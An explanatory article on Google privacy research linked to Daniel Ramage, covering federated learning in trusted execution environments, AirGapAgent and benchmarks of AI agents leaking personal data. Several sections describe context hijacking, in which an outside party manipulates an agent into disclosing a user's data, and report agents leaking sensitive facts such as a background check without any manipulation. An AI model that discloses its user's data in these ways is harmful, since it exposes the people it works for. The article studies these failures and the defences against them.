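When Google announced federated learning in 2017, its main selling point was that the training data stayed on the phone. The 2026 system doesn't meet a widely used 2019 definition of federated learning, which requires each client's raw data to be "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred".

It does meet the definition that Daly and colleagues proposed in *Federated Learning in Practice*, a paper conceived by Zheng Xu and Peter Kairouz and co-authored by Ramage. Under this definition, many clients (phones or organisations' computer systems) still solve a machine-learning problem together, coordinated by a service provider, but there is no requirement about where the data is kept. Clients should have "full control" over their data, which programs may use it, and how those programs anonymise it. The people whose data the clients hold should have "appropriate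 transparency and control", which is a weaker demand.

Daly and colleagues gave three reasons for the change. Large language models don't fit on phones, where the practical limit was about 10 to 20 million parameters. Users couldn't verify what the servers did. And coordinating millions of phones that kept dropping out made federated learning "often possible but seldom easy". The 2026 results support the point about coordination well but barely support the one about model size, since the largest model Google had trained on the new system had 10 million parameters. Larger models will probably require graphics processors that can run in a protected mode.

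The change also fits poorly with the paper's own principle of data minimisation, for which the paper gives sending updates "rather than raw data" as an example. In their 2024 design, Eichner and colleagues still had phones compute the updates, and mentioned training inside TEEs only as a future possibility. The argument for the new system, a good one as long as the TEEs work, is that privacy depends on who can read the data, and Google can't read encrypted uploads. In the old system, Google could have read individual updates whenever it didn't use secure aggregation.

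### If a TEE fails

The old servers kept no individual updates for an intruder to steal, but the new system stores encrypted raw data from millions of phones, potentially for weeks. The key service is supposed to delete each key after a set time, but outsiders can't verify that it does. A TEE has no reliable clock of its own, so after an upload the operator could give it the wrong time and keep a key past its deletion time.

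Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks on the hardware from their guarantee, because they knew of no defence. They also excluded side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a computation takes or which parts of memory it uses. On the AMD chips that Google used, an operator may be able to tell whether a value in encrypted memory has changed without being able to read it. An attacker who learned the random noise could subtract it and undo the differential privacy without seeing the raw data. In 2025, Cheu and colleagues wrote that the system still had no protection against side channels. Their guarantee also assumes that the chip's manufacturer isn't colluding with Google.

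Eichner and colleagues suggested splitting the work cryptographically between several TEEs, ideally from different manufacturers, so that an attacker would have to break more than one. Google has since moved in this direction for analytics. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) announced a system that combines TEEs with a new secure aggregation protocol. Adrià Gascón co-authored the 2024 design, but Ramage isn't in the announcement's byline.

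### Is protected data harmless?

Even perfect TEEs wouldn't answer the objections in *You Still See Me* (Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian, 2024). The three Brown University researchers criticise the idea that data is "good-to-go" once a company has applied privacy technology to it. They argue that companies use such technology to gather data they would otherwise have left alone, and that it can blur who is legally responsible for the results. They also point out that accurate statistics about a group can help a company target its members, including people who never contributed data. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because it limits only what a result reveals about each contributor.

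Recorder is a fair example of their paper's first point, although the paper came out before Google's deployments and isn't about them. The new system lets Google study the contents of private recordings it might otherwise have considered too sensitive to collect. In Google's favour, it took transcripts only from people who had switched on the setting.

As a remedy, Yew and colleagues suggest technical limits on how often, for how long and for what kinds of computation a company can use data. Google's access policies already limit the number of uses and the programs that can run. In Recorder, however, the policy doesn't specify which question the language model must answer. Developers can change the question from "what topic is being discussed?" to "is the user frustrated?" under the same policy, because the noise protects individuals either way. An outsider can therefore confirm that Google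 sees only noisy totals, but can't tell from the policy what Google is counting.

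## What has he proposed for AI agents that handle personal data?

Ramage's work on phones and servers limits what a company can learn from people's data. AI agents raise a different problem because their tasks often require sharing personal data. An LLM agent uses a large language model to carry out tasks for a user, often by dealing with other people or services. Even booking a table or answering an email requires it to disclose some information. Since 2024, Ramage has co-written a design for an agent that shares only what a task needs, a proposal to use a model as a neutral go-between, and a research agenda on the privacy and security of agents.

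### Contextual integrity

Ramage co-wrote *AirGapAgent* with seven others (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses the example of an agent booking a restaurant table to explain why a fixed list of secrets isn't enough, because the same fact can be fine to share in one conversation and wrong to share in another. The agent should give the restaurant a name and a phone number, and may need to mention a peanut allergy. It shouldn't give out the rest of the user's medical history, although a doctor's office could reasonably ask for it.

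They based their work on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means information flows according to the norms of its context. Judging a flow involves asking who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and on what terms it is shared. The agent sends the user's phone number to the restaurant on the understanding that the staff will use it for the booking. If the restaurant then sold the number to an advertiser, the information would be the same, but the recipient and the terms would have changed.

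Ramage had already worked on a related mathematical idea in *Context-Aware Local Differential Privacy* (2020), written with Jayadev Acharya and others. The paper concerns systems in which each phone adds noise to its own answer before sending it. The usual definition of privacy for such systems treats every possible answer as equally sensitive, but if the question is whether someone has searched for a cancer clinic, only "yes" is sensitive.

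Two old survey methods show what an analyst can gain from this. In the first, everyone tells the truth two-thirds of the time and lies otherwise. In the second, everyone whose true answer is "yes" says so, and everyone else tosses a coin to decide what to say. Under both methods, a person who has searched for the clinic is only twice as likely to say "yes" as one who hasn't, so a "yes" is weak evidence that someone has searched for it. But if 100 people in 1,000 have searched for it, the first method's estimate will typically be off by about 45 people and the second's by about 30. Acharya and colleagues found the best possible scheme for yes-or-no data, related it to methods like these, and showed that using context can give the same accuracy with data from fewer people. Bagdasarian and colleagues later pointed out that such methods assume structured data, which limits their use for agents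 that handle emails and conversations.

### AirGapAgent

The simplest way to build an agent is to give a single model the user's data, instructions to protect that data, and messages from an outside party. The outside party can then try to manipulate the model by inventing circumstances in which sharing the data would be appropriate. Bagdasarian and colleagues called this context hijacking and compared it to phishing. They considered it harder to prevent than attempts to extract a fixed secret, because there is usually some context in which the agent should share the data.

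AirGapAgent divides the work between two models:

1. The user describes the task before any contact with the outside party.
2. The first model sees the task and all the user's data, and selects the facts that the task needs. It never sees a message from the outside party.
3. The second model receives only the selected facts and talks to the outside party.
4. If the outside party asks for anything else, the system can ask the user, who decides whether to share it.

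Let t be the task, U all the user's data and q the outside party's question. The ordinary agent's answer is A(q, t, U), where A is the model that does the talking. AirGapAgent's is

A(q, t, M(t, U))

where M is the model that selects the facts. Since q is not an input to M, no wording of the question can change the selection. At worst, the outside party can extract all the facts that M selected.

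To test the design, the researchers had Gemini Ultra invent 20 people with 26 facts each, such as age, medications and favourite food. They wrote eight tasks, which included booking a table and answering a recruiter's questions. The outside party asked a single question about a single fact. In the main test, the agent chose from four possible replies, one of which was a refusal. This is how often the agents protected facts that the task didn't call for:

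| Model | Ordinary agent, no manipulation | Ordinary agent, manipulation | AirGapAgent, manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | 45.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7% | 37.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 31.4% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 34.8% | 90.9% |

The extra protection made the agent less useful. Without manipulation, the ordinary Gemini Ultra agent shared 98.9% of the facts that a task called for, compared with 88.7% for AirGapAgent.

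The 96.7% is also close to a best case, because the main test used only the facts and tasks for which the right answer was clearest. When the test included all the facts and tasks and the agent answered in its own words, AirGapAgent's protection under manipulation was about 84%, compared with 31% for the ordinary agent. The second model can sometimes guess a fact it never received, such as a person's name from an email address.

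The design also relies on the user to describe the task clearly. When the researchers gave the first model only a broad category, such as recommendations, instead of the specific task, average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even with no manipulation. Even with a clear description, it is difficult to judge what information a task calls for. Gemini Ultra produced the answer key, which the researchers checked by hand. The key listed holiday preferences as appropriate for a job interview because an employer might need to plan shifts.

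### Tests of newer agents

The models in that test are long out of date, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. In several tests from 2026, agents often failed to respect context even when nobody was trying to trick them.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks involving applications such as email, calendars and documents. Claude Opus 5 leaked protected information least often, in 32.5% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash most often, in 94.4%. The agents were much better at protecting obvious identifiers than facts whose sensitivity depends on who will read them. On average, they leaked credit-card information 17.1% of the time and personal preferences 84.7%. In one task, a recruiter asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to update a hiring manager on a candidate, and the agent included a sensitive background check.

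Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, found an average leakage rate of 67.9% across 15 agents. In one of their examples, a user wants to send a colleague a list of office supplies, and the agent adds items from the user's personal shopping. An agent's skill at the task was a poor predictor of how often it leaked. Claude Opus 4.7 included all the required information in 81.2% of scenarios and leaked in 13.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included it in 96.6% and leaked in 98.3%.

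Both tests are deliberately hard. Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios where other models leaked, and Guo and colleagues worded their instructions to lead agents to share too much. The results are more useful for comparing agents than for estimating how often they leak in everyday use.

AirGapAgent's design would only partly solve this problem. Its first model selected from a tidy list of facts, but a real agent searches mailboxes and documents, where a single email can contain both a fact the task needs and one the agent shouldn't pass on. In *AgentPrivArena*, Wang and Zhang (2026) instead check what an agent is about to send. A separate model lists the facts the agent has read, then approves each one, replaces it with vaguer wording or blocks it. Across five agents, the check cut the average share of tasks with a leak from 46.8% to 17.8%, with almost no loss of helpfulness. A general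 instruction to protect privacy reduced the share only to 43.0%. But the checking model reads material that outsiders may have written, so an attacker could try to manipulate it too, a risk that AirGapAgent's first model avoids.

AirGapAgent's fallback of asking the user also has a drawback, since people tire of constant requests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compares 21 research systems, including AirGapAgent, with five commercial agents. It describes the commercial agents' only alternative to constant requests as AI checks, which users can't always control.

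### A model as the trusted third party

Sometimes two people want an answer that depends on private data from both of them. In the classic example, they want to know who is richer without revealing how much either has. They could each tell a trusted friend the amount. In 1982, the computer scientist Andrew Yao showed how cryptography could replace the friend. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) proposed using a machine-learning model in that role. The seven authors are listed in reverse alphabetical order, so Ramage's second place doesn't indicate his share of the work.

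They call their proposal a trusted capable model environment. The two people first agree on a model, such as Google's Gemma, and on a prompt that asks which of two numbers is bigger. They also agree that the inputs must be whole numbers and that the only permitted outputs are "first" and "second". The environment needs three properties:

- **Statelessness:** the model keeps nothing from one use to the next.
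- **Explicit information flow control:** fixed rules govern what can enter and leave, and the participants can verify that the agreed model, prompt and rules are in use.
- **A trustworthy and capable model:** the model can do the task well enough, and behaves as the participants expect.

Shumailov and colleagues say that all three are only partly achievable so far. A trusted execution environment can provide some of them. Google's Recorder system, which resets its language model after each transcript, is a practical example of a similar idea.

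Limiting what each answer reveals is not enough if people can keep asking. If wealth is stored as a 32-bit number, someone who could repeat the comparison with 32 well-chosen amounts could work out the other person's exact wealth. Cryptography alone doesn't prevent this. A stateless model can't count the questions, so the system around it would have to count them.

For a comparison this simple, cryptography is the better choice. It probably takes less computation, and its security rests on mathematical assumptions that researchers have studied closely. But it requires expressing the task as a circuit of logical operations, and larger circuits take more computation. Building such a circuit isn't feasible for a question such as whether two research groups are working on the same idea. A model could read both groups' project lists and answer only yes or no.

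In return, the participants have to accept guarantees that Shumailov and colleagues describe as "more heuristic and thus weaker". Part of this weakness is unavoidable, because a task defined in ordinary language may have no exact function against which an answer could be proved correct. Participants can fully verify a model only if its weights are public, but public weights make it easier for attackers to prepare inputs that fool it.

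In the paper's only experiment, the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 1,000 small random networks whose points each had one of three colours, and asked whether any two connected points shared a colour. The model answered correctly only 35% of the time. It approved just 14% of the valid colourings, although 83% of the colourings it approved were valid. These figures imply that almost three-quarters of the colourings were valid, so approving every one would have been much more accurate. The model was more reliable at writing code to check a colouring. Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

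In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built a prototype. They write that Shumailov and colleagues described the idea but gave no concrete details of how to carry it out. They found that a model running inside a trusted execution environment could still reveal the private inputs in its answers, so they trained the model not to repeat sensitive text and added a monitor that rewords answers that reveal it indirectly.

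In one of their examples, three parties each hold a private list of the drugs they prescribe and learn only which drug classes they share. Across three applications, the prototype leaked very little, and the model's performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. Duddu and He excluded side-channel attacks and assumed that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer, so the hardware's known weaknesses remain.

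### The 2026 research agenda

Ramage's Google profile lists *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, a 2026 Google technical report. The full citation in *How Agents Ask for Permission* names 66 authors, with Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai first and Ramage among the rest in alphabetical order. Nissenbaum, who devised contextual integrity, is also an author. Because the report has so many authors, it is weak evidence of Ramage's personal views, and neither it nor the two earlier papers should be taken as his position on the wider risks of AI.

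According to the abstract, highly capable autonomous agents challenge the accepted principles of secure and private engineering. The authors want engineers to build agents that understand social norms and act appropriately by design, and they list open problems for researchers. Bagdasarian had posted a shorter list in November 2025, after a keynote at a security workshop. The agenda is a later and much larger effort, so its list may differ, but Bagdasarian (2025) named four problems:

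- **Social norms:** how can an agent know what is appropriate?
- **Evaluation:** what data would show whether it has behaved appropriately?
- **Interfaces:** how should people interact with agents?
- **Several agents:** when agents interact, which of them is right?

Bagdasarian called the underlying difficulties "unsolvable in general" but thought a separate policy for each situation could reduce the risks. Tsai and Bagdasarian's *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) develops that approach. Ramage appears only in its acknowledgements. Google also presented contextual integrity as an alternative to static security rules at a May 2026 workshop, described in CPDP's *Contextual Integrity for AI Agents*. Sarah de Haas, another of the agenda's authors, hosted the workshop. Its discussion questions included how to define correct behaviour when nobody can specify it for every scenario, and how to allow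 for cultural differences.

Contextual integrity is harder to apply when an agent works across many contexts. An assistant that moves a work meeting to make room for a hospital appointment is dealing with two sets of norms. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, their report on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia, that agents may also operate across jurisdictions, cultures and organisations with conflicting assumptions about fairness, autonomy and acceptable risk. An agent that tries to follow the norms of its context would first have to work out whose norms apply. Goel and Gurevych nevertheless consider the theory well suited to agents that cross contexts, because it provides a way to assess whether information from one context is appropriate for a recipient in another.

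*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) cites a position paper that criticises many studies for using only a simplified version of the theory. The criticism applies to AirGapAgent, which replaced social norms with a one-sentence instruction to share what the goal required "for a US English speaker in North America". Bagdasarian and colleagues acknowledged the simplification and left a fuller analysis of norms to later work. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) defends the approach on practical grounds, arguing that even partial adherence to the theory can make agents more trustworthy.

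*Loyal Agents* (2026) raises another objection, that contextual norms don't capture the threat from opponents who probe an agent for information they can use against its user. For example, a seller might try to learn a buyer's top price. The objection may be too strong, because "don't tell the seller your limit" is itself a norm of bargaining. But an agent would also have to notice when harmless-looking answers together reveal the limit.

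Wang and Zhang's experiment offers some evidence on the theory's practical value. They ran the same check with three criteria. When the checking model looked only for facts that identified other people, agents leaked in 26.5% of tasks. When it checked whether each fact was necessary for the task, the figure was 19.7%, and with contextual integrity it was 17.8%. The much simpler necessity test did almost as well as contextual integrity, even though the tasks came from a benchmark built on that theory, which may have given it an advantage.
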